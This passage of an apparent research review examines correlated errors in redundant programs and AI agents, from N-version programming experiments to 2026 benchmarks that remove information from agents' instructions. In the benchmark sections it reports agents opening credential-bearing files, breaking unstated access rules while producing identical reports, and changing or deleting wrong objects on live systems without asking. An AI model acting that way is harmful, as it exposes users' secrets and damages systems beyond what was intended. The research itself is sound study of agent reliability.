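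All four definitions treat every error as equally bad, although a revenue list may share eight of its ten names with the orders list. Randell (2008), in *System Complexity, Dependability and Failures*, a lecture on computer reliability, includes severity by calling a system dependable if its failures are not unacceptably frequent or severe from a given viewpoint. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a more precise measure for its own work: a mathematically well-defined function, however slow to compute, that scores how good each output is. Such a function could give partial credit for a list with eight of the right names, but someone would still have to decide which names are right.

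### Multiplying errors when an early choice matters

How an error is defined also affects the formula (1 − e)ⁿ, the usual estimate of the chance that n steps all succeed. Yann LeCun uses this formula to argue that today's language models can't produce long, correct answers. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) defines e as the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, which he draws as a small tree inside a larger tree of all possible texts. His version of the argument therefore allows for many acceptable answers.

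Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, questions the formula's assumption that a run never recovers from an error. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of knocking a run off course, but a run that is off course has a 10% chance per step of recovering, perhaps because a checking program finds the mistake. After 1,000 steps, the run is on course about 91% of the time, whereas the formula gives 0.004%. Miranda proposes to test whether such a model fits real systems better than the formula does. The model would probably suit a proof or a program with good tests better than the customer list, where no check reveals that the manager meant orders.

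An agent's early choices also change which later steps are correct. For example, it should add up invoices if it has chosen to measure revenue, but count orders if it has chosen order volume instead. Multiplying the steps' success probabilities therefore gives the right overall probability only if each step's error rate is calculated given the earlier choices.

Suppose that 60% of copies choose revenue and 40% choose orders, and that 99 routine steps follow, each with a 0.1% chance of error. With either ranking, a copy completes the routine steps without a mistake 91% of the time, so 54% of all copies produce a correct revenue list. If a grader marks every step against a key based on revenue, the copies that chose orders are wrong at every step, however well they carry out their own plan, and the average error rate per step is about 40%. With e at 40% and n at 100, the formula gives a chance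 of success below one in 10²², even though 54% of the copies match the key at every step.

The agent chooses a ranking only once, so it is a mistake to count that decision 100 times. The chance of success is the chance of making the right choice, multiplied by 0.999⁹⁹ for the 99 routine steps. This gives 54% if only ranking by revenue is right, 36% if only ranking by orders is right, and 91% if either is acceptable. Doubling the number of routine steps would lower the 54% only to 49%.

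### Does intention settle what is correct?

Many people would say that an output is wrong if it isn't what the user meant, and that the other three definitions, which use the answer key, the acceptable set and the observer's probabilities, are only attempts to estimate that. *Dependability and its Threats* defines a system's function as what it is intended to do, and a specification as a description of that function. A service can then fail because the system doesn't comply with its specification, or because the specification didn't describe the function adequately. An agent that sends a revenue list when the manager meant orders has complied with her message, but the message didn't adequately describe what she wanted. AI alignment researchers often state their goal in similar terms, as building agents that act in accordance with their users' intentions.

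This fits ordinary experience. When the manager opens the revenue list and replies that she meant orders, she seems to be reporting what she already meant when she wrote the original message. The agent may have had no way of knowing this, which excuses the mistake, but the list is still wrong.

The opposing view is that users often have no settled intention to match. The manager may have written "top customers" without thinking about how to rank them. Randell, a co-author of those definitions, partly supports this view in his lecture. He argues that whether something counts as a failure depends on a "judgemental system", which might be an automatic failure detector, a person with a specification or a court of enquiry looking back on events. Different judges may reach different verdicts, and so may the same judge at different times. A specification could settle the question if it were complete,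 accurate and agreed, but it is often itself at fault. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) traced many of the failures shared by AI-written programs to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. *System Dependability*, a handbook chapter on systems that include people as well as machines, also argues that failure is a judgement and not an absolute.

Randell adds that the judge may also fail, as determined by a higher judge. This resembles Shannon's problem of checking the checker, but von Neumann always had a truth table that defined the correct output. If the manager approves the revenue list on Monday and rejects it on Friday, there is no truth table to show which verdict was wrong.

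Still, Randell was discussing conventional computer systems, and changing verdicts don't prove that there was no intention. The manager could have meant one thing on Monday and another on Friday. A defender of the intention view can also reply that she needn't have thought about the ranking, so long as she would have said "by orders" if the agent had asked. That seems right if she would have given the same answer however the agent phrased the question. But if she would have picked whichever option the agent listed first, there was no single reading for the agent to miss, and asking her would have created a preference instead of revealing one. Researchers could look for this by asking many users the same question and varying the order of the options.

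When the answer does depend on the order, the rate of mismatch with the intended reading is undefined. The corrupt files are still wrong. An observer can also still forecast how likely the manager is to accept each list on seeing it, but these probabilities needn't add up to 100%, since she might accept more than one. If she would accept a revenue list 90% of the time and an orders list 80% of the time, the vote for revenue has an expected error rate of 10%, and asking her first could lower that rate by at most ten percentage points.

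## Experiments with independently produced programs and answers

Software engineers measured how often redundant programs fail together long before language models could write code. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and a vote decides the output. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes, because comparing outputs can't catch a mistake that every version makes. By the mid-1980s, two-version systems controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the two programs disagreed. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that both were right whenever they agreed.

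### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported the best-known test of the method in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for an imaginary missile-defence system. The program takes up to 100 radar echoes, given as points on a plane, and checks 15 conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size. It then combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. It produces 241 outputs for each input, including the intermediate results.

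Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs, and recorded a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

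The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved students from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. The group's most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that shared several faults with other programs.

The experimenters had taken unusual care to keep ambiguity out of the specification. They had fixed unexpected ambiguities found when it was used in an earlier project. Students could email questions, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. All the students had to compare numbers with the same function, which used only the first six significant digits, because rounding differences had made sound programs appear to fail in the earlier project (the consistent comparison problem again).

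Knight and Leveson concluded that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result after rounding. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it involved.

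Voting would still have greatly reduced failures. The published counts imply that an average group of three programs would have failed on about 37 of the million inputs, compared with 702 for an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on about one input.

### Why programs fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programmers who work separately need not produce programs that fail independently. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. If a manager picks two programmers at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

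p² + σ²,

where p is the average failure rate of a single program and σ² is the variance of θ across inputs. Independence would give p² alone, which is correct only if every input is equally hard. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls this model the first major breakthrough in the mathematics of software diversity. It also examines whether debugging, which makes each version more reliable, may leave the versions less diverse.

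Suppose that a clause in a specification has two readings, which lead to different outputs on 1% of inputs, and that 40% of programmers choose the wrong one. A single program then fails 0.4% of the time. Two programs fail together 0.16% of the time, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Now suppose that the clause is clear but requires difficult geometry, which 40% of programmers get wrong, again affecting 1% of inputs. All the numbers are the same, because θ describes how many programs fail on an input but doesn't show why they fail.

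Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, so they tried plausible shapes for it. In one example, a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and θ never exceeds 10%. Five randomly chosen programs would reduce the failure rate more than 100,000-fold if they failed independently, but in the example they reduce it only about 100-fold. It takes 17 programs to reach the reliability that five independent programs would have. If θ is above one half on some inputs, adding programs makes the vote worse on those inputs, as with the ambiguous steps discussed earlier.

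Engineers have long suspected that specifications cause some of the mistakes that independently written programs share. One team in the 1980s commissioned two independent specifications and checked them against each other with formal methods before anyone wrote a program. According to Ron and colleagues, a 1995 review by Peter Bishop identified ambiguities and omissions in specifications as important sources of common-mode faults. But measurements are scarce, and Shape of Code's author knows of no published study of how much a shared specification contributes to shared mistakes. Some recent papers cite the 1986 experiment as evidence that ambiguity causes joint failures, although Knight and Leveson say the opposite.

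### The same specification, given to coding agents

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents. They asked each of 23 models, running in five harnesses, to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 combinations. The agents received the 1986 specification word for word, 15 worked examples and the number-comparison function. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200 tests. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 never produced the required program.

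The table compares the two experiments. The figures for student groups and independent groups are calculated from the published counts. Every row after the second gives a number of inputs out of a million.

| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Two or more programs failed together | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
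| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 1 | 0.3 |

Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence for N-version programming with agents, because the average number of failures fell by two-thirds and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. With voting, no group failed more than 419 times, whereas the worst single program failed 10,469 times.

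However, that one bad program accounts for much of the improvement. Without it, a single program averages about 173 failures and a group of three about 123, so voting removes less than a third of the failures. One of the students' programs was also very bad, but even without it, voting in groups of three would have reduced their failures at least eightfold.

Voting helped the agents' programs less than the students', even though they had fewer joint failures, because each joint failure involved more programs. When students' programs failed together, usually only two to four of the 27 were wrong. The agents' results fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A random group of three has a 31% chance of including at least two of those 18, in which case it fails on all 419 inputs. This pattern, together with two other programs that fail on the same ten inputs,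 exactly reproduces the 11,844 perfect groups and the average of 131 failures.

A vote among all 48 programs would have been right on every input, because 30 of them handle the 419 inputs correctly. If 25 programs had shared the fault instead of 18, the vote would have failed on all 419.

### Which clauses went wrong

The most common fault concerned two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

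Two other conditions concern the angle formed by three points. An angle can be measured in either direction, so 170° one way is 190° the other. Some programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured angles in the opposite direction from the reference program. The direction makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it sometimes does after rounding to six digits. Ron and colleagues classify this fault as an ambiguity in the specification.

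The remaining faults were less common. Some programs used the wrong formula for a circle's radius, or ignored clauses stating that a condition is false when there are too few points. Another condition in the specification refers to the distance of a point from "the line joining" two others. At least one program measured the distance to the segment, while the reference used the infinite line through both points. Ron and colleagues count this as a programming error, but a reasonable person could read the phrase either way.

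The paper doesn't report how many failures each fault caused, but its other results allow a good estimate. The Rust programs failed only on the two circle conditions, and at least two of them failed together on 419 inputs, so the circle fault accounts for 419 of the 429 joint failures. The other ten came from one Pascal program and one Python program, most likely the Gemini programs with the other angle. Hard geometry therefore caused about 98% of the joint failures and ambiguity about 2%.

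In their conclusion, Ron and colleagues trace the failures to "a small set of specification weaknesses". This seems wrong for the circle fault, because the specification clearly requires the points to lie within or on the circle. The agents appear to have understood the question but made a mathematical mistake.

The circle fault appeared in all three languages and in programs from several harnesses, although none of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex ever failed. Each combination ran only once, so the experiment can't show how often a given agent would repeat the fault. The specification has also been public for decades, and the models may have learned from the same discussions of it.

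### Shared failures on precise problems

A larger experiment used problems with little ambiguity. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming-contest problems to 12 models. Contest problems have precise specifications and a single correct behaviour, and the researchers dropped six that allowed several valid outputs. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, programming language and prompt style.

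Once programs that failed three basic tests were discarded, voting among three programs achieved 43% of the gain that independent failures would have brought, and voting among five achieved 44%. The share of cases in which the result passed every test rose from 88% for one program to 91% for five, whereas independent failures would have raised it to roughly 95%.

The figures were lower for groups of programs from the same model, at 27% for three programs and 24% for five. Those groups are the closest match to running several copies of one agent. Mixing models helped, mixing programming languages helped a little, and varying the prompt made hardly any difference. Even the best pair of models did slightly worse (97%) than its stronger member alone (98%).

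The researchers read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that many shared a cause. In one problem, 254 programs used a slow method that ran out of time on large inputs, and 209 of these came from four models. The strongest models avoided the mistake. In another problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most made the same error of relying on overall totals when the arrangement of values on a grid mattered.

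Their calculation of the potential gain assumes that all the tests for a problem are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee argue that differences in difficulty alone would cause some shortfall. Failures did overlap more on extreme inputs. They coincided significantly more often than chance for 72% of program pairs on tests at the limits of what the problem allowed, compared with 66% on ordinary tests.

In practice, it hardly matters whether difficulty or some other shared weakness reduces the gain from redundancy. Correlated failure is common on clearly worded problems, so it does not prove ambiguity. If five copies of an agent all get a task wrong, the instruction may have been unclear, or the task may have been hard for that model.

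### When different models give the same wrong answer

Two programs can fail on the same input but produce different wrong outputs. Multiple-choice questions show how often models choose the same wrong answer, which matters more for a vote than how often they fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two public collections of results. In one, 71 models had answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

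Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and, where known, shared architectures. One reason may be that better models make fewer mistakes on easy questions, so their remaining errors are on questions with an especially plausible wrong option. Whatever the reason, choosing the most accurate models for a committee may make its members' errors more alike.

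Newer models have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. They don't explain exactly how they calculated this, so it may not be comparable with the figures for pairs of models. A majority vote among the 15 scored 84%, below the best model's 91%. On 98% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often chose a different one.

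Numerical estimates let researchers separate random errors from shared ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to questions that call for a rough estimate, often of a very large or very small quantity. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and a random remainder. Averaging the answers of several copies of a model reduces only the remainder, but the average error on each question accounted for about 91% of the variation in a typical model's errors.

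As a result, averaging 30 copies reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. If the copies' answers had been centred on the truth for each question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. For a given question, the copies' remaining errors were almost uncorrelated, so dependence between copies does not explain the small reduction. Letting the copies debate for three rounds reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but barely changed the error they shared, so their closer agreement was almost no evidence of greater accuracy.

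### When the answer key is one reading among several

All these experiments measure failure against a fixed answer key, so researchers can count exactly how often copies are wrong together. Knight and Leveson pointed out that their test would miss any mistake their reference program shared with all 27 others, and that finding one would only strengthen their case that failures are correlated. But a key can also mark an acceptable output as wrong, as with the customer lists.

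The angle conditions in the missile specification are a small example. Its glossary lets programmers measure an angle in either direction. Suppose one program measures an angle as 0.500001 radians, and the condition is true if the angle is less than 0.500004. These numbers differ in the sixth significant digit, so the condition is true. A program that measures in the other direction gets 5.783184, which must exceed 5.783181. Both numbers round to 5.78318, so the comparison function treats them as equal and the condition is false. Both programs follow the specification, but only one can match the reference.

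The ten joint failures may come from the choice of angle. If they do, and Ron and colleagues had written their reference program with the other angle, the two programs that failed on those inputs would have been right and the other 46 wrong. The number of programs that never failed would have dropped from 27 to 2, and the number of perfect groups of three from 11,844 to 46, even though no program had changed. The average number of failures per group would have risen only from 131 to 141, because the ambiguity affects so few inputs. With an instruction such as "our top customers", the choice of key could affect almost every output.

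Some of the legal questions may have similar problems. Of the five that all 15 models got wrong, Manrique and colleagues attribute one to ambiguity, one to a contested legal doctrine and one to a document the models needed but did not receive. Under the answer key, these three count as shared errors, just like plain mistakes about the law. Fortuna and Bertalanič likewise warn that correlation between errors isn't enough to identify their cause. They flagged 5.5% of the answers in their key as possible mistakes, but removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%, so a faulty key is not the main explanation in their study.

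When the answer key is one person's judgement, the key itself can make models' measured errors correlate. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés matched job descriptions, and compared these ratings with human ratings, which the researchers acknowledge are subjective. The models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this is probably real error that the models share. But if a human rater is unusually harsh towards one applicant, every model appears to overrate that applicant, even if most other people would agree with the models.

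## Experiments that remove information from agents' instructions

When several agents fail the same existing problem, researchers can seldom tell whether the problem was hard or its wording unclear. To separate the two, they can start with a task that agents can already do. They delete part of the instruction or make it vague, change as little else as possible, and grade the results against the original instruction, which the agents never see. If success falls sharply, the missing information is the likely cause, because the work itself is no harder than before.

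Several groups built benchmarks in 2026 that remove information from agents' instructions, and all found that agents succeeded much less often. The benchmarks differ in how they score an agent that follows the shortened instruction exactly, which affects how much of the failure counts as error.

### Deleting a phrase at a time

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, uses tasks from three existing collections: office work in a simulated software company, repairs to real code, and requests that require an agent to choose among many software tools. It includes only tasks that agents could at least partly complete when given the full instruction.

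A language model divides each instruction into short pieces of information, such as a file name, a date range or a calculation to perform. It gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality estimates how badly the task goes wrong if an agent uses the wrong value, and guessability estimates whether an agent could work out the right one. The priority for removal is

criticality × (1 − guessability).

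The name of a required output file has a priority of 1, because the task fails if the name is wrong and nobody could guess the right one. The name of an input file may have a priority of only 0.5, because the agent could find it by looking in the folder.

The model then deletes one or two pieces or replaces them with looser wording. In one spreadsheet task, the original instruction is to make the header cells sky blue, and it includes the exact colour code. The deleted version mentions only changing the background colour, the vague version uses "a specific shade of blue", and the generic version uses "an appropriate color". An agent attempts each new instruction three times, and the results determine which of four classes the instruction falls into. The table gives the counts for 13 office tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent.

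| Class | Results of the runs | Deleted | Vague | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run failed | 146 | 173 | 151 |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeded, but the results varied | 54 | 39 | 54 |
| Benign | Every run succeeded | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| New task | Every run reached the same unsuccessful result, and it fitted the shortened instruction | 18 | 12 | 18 |

Of the 233 deletions, 70% made every run fail (a figure that includes deletions classed as new tasks), and only 6% did no harm. Vague wording was worse. The agent succeeded at least once on 19% of the vague instructions, compared with 30% of those with a deletion, even though a vague phrase such as "a specific shade of blue" gives more information than no colour at all. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "the file" leads agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas an obvious gap may alert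 them that something is missing. This explanation is plausible, but the counts come from one model and don't test it.

Five models attempted the tool-use tasks, and a task counted as solved if any of three runs succeeded. The models solved 87% to 100% of the tasks with full instructions, 45% to 61% with one piece missing, and 35% to 44% with two missing. The size of this fall depends partly on Pu and colleagues' decision to make half of these 100 instructions outcome-critical. They also chose tasks that three of the models had already solved, so those three automatically score 100% on the full instructions. The other two were not used in the selection and scored 87% and 93%, so selection probably explains only a small part of the fall.

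Average success on code repairs fell less, from 91% to 73%, presumably because the code often contains what the instruction leaves out. Different models also failed on different instructions. On the 31 outcome-critical code instructions, GPT-5.2 failed every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at least once on 45% of them and Gemini 3 Flash on 39%. The instructions appear to have been classified using GPT-5.2's runs, so a fresh set of its runs might have succeeded on a few. Still, mixing models may help when an agent can find the missing information somewhere. On the outcome-critical tool-use instructions, none of the five models exceeded 14%.

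*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and found drops in success of a similar size. On operating-system and database tasks, success fell by 41% to 50% on average, depending on the type of fault in the instruction. On tasks that call online services, it fell by 13% to 34%, and three models did slightly better with ambiguous wording than with the clear original. The faults included false assumptions and altered values as well as missing information, and an agent that receives a wrong value may have no reason to doubt it.

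### Unanimous failures that Pu and colleagues left out

The "new task" class matters for redundancy because all runs of the same instruction agreed. In Pu and colleagues' example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" is shortened to "Find me all users". Every run returns the complete list, which fails the original tests, but a language model acting as judge finds that the list satisfies the shortened instruction. Pu and colleagues drop such instructions from the benchmark because they consider them valid tasks in their own right.

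Dropping these cases makes sense for Pu and colleagues' purpose, which is to test whether agents notice that something is missing. Nothing in "Find me all users" looks incomplete, and an agent that asked about age ranges would be a nuisance. But a user who forgot to mention the age range still gets the wrong list. Five copies of the agent would all return that list, and a vote among them would be unanimous. The experiment therefore leaves out some of the failures that voting is least able to detect.

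The filter's judge must reject any result for which the agent made a connection that the prompt doesn't explicitly ask for. The filter therefore removes cases in which agents followed the words literally and the user had left out a condition, but it should keep shared misreadings that rest on an assumption, if the judge applies the rule consistently. For example, if every copy takes "our top customers" to mean those with the highest revenue, the agents have added the ranking by revenue themselves, so the instruction should stay in the benchmark as outcome-critical.

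Of the 164 instructions with deleted information on which every run failed, the filter removed 18 (11%). The counts don't show how many of the other 146 failed in the same way each time. Pu and colleagues record each result as a list of passed and failed checkpoints, so two runs that fail every checkpoint look identical even if one ranked customers by revenue and the other by number of orders. Counting the shared misreadings would require comparing what the agents produced.

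### Gaps in goals, context and constraints

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with newer models. They adapted 48 practical tasks, such as merging data files, scheduling meetings and setting access permissions. Each task has a full instruction and six weakened ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

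In one task, the full instruction is to count the lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the instruction is to provide "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with a missing goal names the file and lists some restrictions but leaves out what the agent should do. The correct output in the answer key is a line count for all three versions.

A run counts as complete if it produces the required result through the required steps, compliant if it breaks none of the original rules, and successful if it is both complete and compliant.

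| Instruction | Complete | Compliant | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

With an unclear goal or context, most runs broke no rules but didn't produce the required result. Some of these agents sensibly asked the user a question. This happened in 32% of runs when the goal was missing, but nobody replied, and a run that stopped to wait for an answer counted as incomplete. Ambiguous context increased token use the most, by 69% compared with the full instruction, probably because agents searched through and compared several possible sources of data.

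Performance on full instructions poorly predicted performance on weakened ones. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 82% of runs with the full instruction, about the same as DeepSeek V4 Flash. With weakened instructions, Luna succeeded in 14% of runs and Flash in 25%, averaged over the six kinds of gap. A company that measured error rates only on well-specified tasks would have seen little difference between the two models.

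### Breaking a rule that nobody stated

When Huang and colleagues removed the constraints from the instruction, agents completed slightly more tasks than with the full instruction. None of the runs counted as a success, because all of the roughly 2,200 completed runs broke a rule that the agent had never seen.

For example, in a meeting-scheduling task, the full instruction forbids the agent to open protected profiles or validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these expose private account details and credentials. The version without the constraint drops the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the validation packet is following this instruction, and it can't tell from the description that the packet contains credentials.

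The error rate here is 100% if an error is a mismatch with the answer key, but it would be about 22% if the key accepted anything that the weakened instruction allows, because 77.5% of the runs completed the task. The definition of an error therefore affects the rate more than the choice of model or harness does, since all 20 combinations of model and harness scored zero against the answer key.

There is a good case for counting these runs as failures, because the credentials are exposed whether or not anyone told the agent to avoid them, and people reasonably expect an assistant to observe some rules without being told. It seems fairer, though, to say that the system as a whole failed, and that the fault lay in the instruction and the tools. A new employee who found a file of passwords would recognise it and know not to copy it into a report, whereas these agents had a neutral description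 and an invitation to look. The result is strong evidence that agents follow invitations to use the material in front of them, but much weaker evidence that they ignore rules a sensible person would take for granted.

The versions with an ambiguous constraint test the agents' judgement a little better. The scheduling request still forbids "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", but the tool descriptions present the validation packet as necessary to finish the job. Across all tasks with an ambiguous constraint, 47% of runs complied.

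A vote on finished work can miss such violations. In a task that summarises website access logs, DeepSeek V4 Pro made 12 runs in two harnesses, half with the full instruction and half with an ambiguous constraint. All 12 reports were byte-identical, yet the agent had broken an access rule in five of the runs. To catch this, the harness would have to compare the agents' actions as well as their outputs. Even that may not help if the rule is unstated, because nearly all the copies will have opened the same forbidden files. A harness that blocks access to the credentials would be much more reliable than a vote.

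### How often repeated runs fail together

Each model and harness attempted each instruction three times, so the results also show what running several copies might achieve. The table below covers 960 groups of three runs for each kind of instruction. The column for at least two successes is calculated from the other three columns and is accurate to about 0.1 percentage points.

| Instruction | A single run succeeds | At least two of three succeed | At least one of three succeeds | All three succeed |
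|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 76.5% | 77.6% | 85.0% | 67.0% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 24.5% | 39.7% | 10.8% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 10.3% | 23.8% | 3.4% |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 26.4% | 42.9% | 14.2% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 16.8% | 34.3% | 7.2% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 33.7% | 34.3% | 43.3% | 23.5% |
| Missing constraint | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Even if a harness could recognise that two successful runs agreed despite different wording, a majority vote of three runs would have succeeded about as often as a single run. For unclear goals and context, it would have done slightly worse. Theory predicts this when a single run is more likely to fail than succeed on most of the instructions.

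With an ambiguous constraint, all three runs failed in 57% of groups. A single run failed 66% of the time, so all three would have failed in only 29% of groups if the runs were independent and every group had the same chance of failure. Much of the excess may come from averaging over easy and hard combinations of task, model and harness. With the full instructions, all three runs also failed more often than expected under the same assumptions, in 15% of groups rather than about 1%.

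When the goal is missing, picking a successful run whenever there was one would raise the success rate from 12.5% to 23.8%, but this would require knowing what the user wanted. Selection would not help when a constraint is missing, because there were no successful runs to pick.

These figures don't show whether the failed runs misread the instruction in the same way. Asked for a suitable summary, one copy might count words, another might describe the file's contents and a third might stop to ask, and all three would fail. A vote would then produce no majority, although the harness might be able to treat the disagreement as a sign that the instruction is unclear.

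### Acting on the wrong object

An agent that guesses wrong can do more damage than one that leaves a report unfinished. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on routine jobs on live software, such as deleting old branches of code and rolling back releases. They based 69 tasks on documented incidents, security flaws and the known behaviour of tools, and wrote 32 versions of each task's instruction. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the object, and whether the action affects a contained test system or a shared live one. The agents worked without human approval, and a program compared the state of the system before and after each run.

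The five combinations of model and harness acted in 48% to 83% of runs, and in 56% to 68% of those runs they changed the wrong object or went further than intended. Imprecise references did the most harm. When the instruction named a unique object, the agents did exactly what was intended in 68% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest wording, such as "the old one" where several objects might qualify, they did so in 9% of such runs and changed a wrong object in 75%.

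The agents became only slightly more cautious as the wording became vaguer, acting in 60% of runs, down from 71%. They acted about equally often whether the instruction pointed to a test system or a live one.

DeepSeek V4 did exactly what was intended in 37% of all its runs, the best result of the five models. It also changed a wrong object in 32%, the worst result, because it nearly always acted without asking and posed a question in fewer than 2% of runs. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rank it first. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of runs, depending on the harness. Another small model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's harness but only 11% in another. A harness that discourages questions can therefore be a shared cause of failure for every copy that runs in it.

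Ji and colleagues measure individual runs, so their results don't show whether several copies would choose the same wrong object. If the copies chose different ones, a vote would give little basis for picking among them. The vote would also have to happen before any copy changed the live system, because five copies that each delete a branch can do five times the damage. A harness would therefore need to collect the copies' proposals and carry out at most one.

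### Well-sourced answers to a different question

Deep research agents search the web and write long reports with references. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) began *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* by studying what users of these agents leave out of their questions. Three junior researchers used one for two weeks and reworded each question until they were satisfied with the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that was missing from the first attempt. The added information usually limited the scope, for example to a place or period, supplied a technical term, or stated a preference about the answer.

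Wen and colleagues had a model remove the same kinds of information from questions in three research benchmarks, then graded the agents' reports against the original questions. With all three kinds removed, average scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. The share of citations that supported their claims didn't change significantly, so checking every reference would not have revealed that a report answered the wrong question.

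They also sorted the replies by how the agent dealt with the missing information. In "ask" replies, the agent requests clarification. In "assume" replies, it acknowledges the gap, states an assumption and carries on. In "unaware" replies, it shows no sign of noticing the gap. On ResearchQA, the largest of the three benchmarks, between 74% and 93% of replies to the vaguest questions were "unaware", depending on the agent. GPT-5.4 asked in 18% of cases, and the other two agents hardly ever did. On another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, the agents stated assumptions more often, but between 48% and 80% of replies were still "unaware".

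Replies that stated an assumption generally lost more marks than replies that showed no awareness of the missing information. Agents may notice only the larger gaps, where any guess is likely to be wrong, so this difference doesn't mean that stating assumptions is harmful. A stated assumption also lets the reader see which question the agent answered. If all the copies share a misreading, a sentence such as "I have ranked customers by revenue" may be the only sign of it.

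When questions were vaguer, more of the words in the agents' search queries did not come from the question, earlier searches or the documents they had found. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents filled the gaps with associations from their training, which may be where their default readings come from. If so, copies of one model would tend to fill the same gap in similar ways, though the experiment didn't compare copies.

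Some reasonable answers lost marks. One question was about the advantages and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, an agent wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Its report may have been a perfectly good answer to the question it received. Pu and colleagues might have excluded the altered question because it had become a new task, whereas Wen and colleagues count the lower score as a loss of quality.

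In another question, the phrases "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" replaced sodium hydroxide and zeolite. The agent discussed both substances anyway, and its score rose from 0.59 to 0.84. One pair of answers is weak evidence, but it suggests that some missing details are easy to guess.

### Artificial gaps and a single hidden intention

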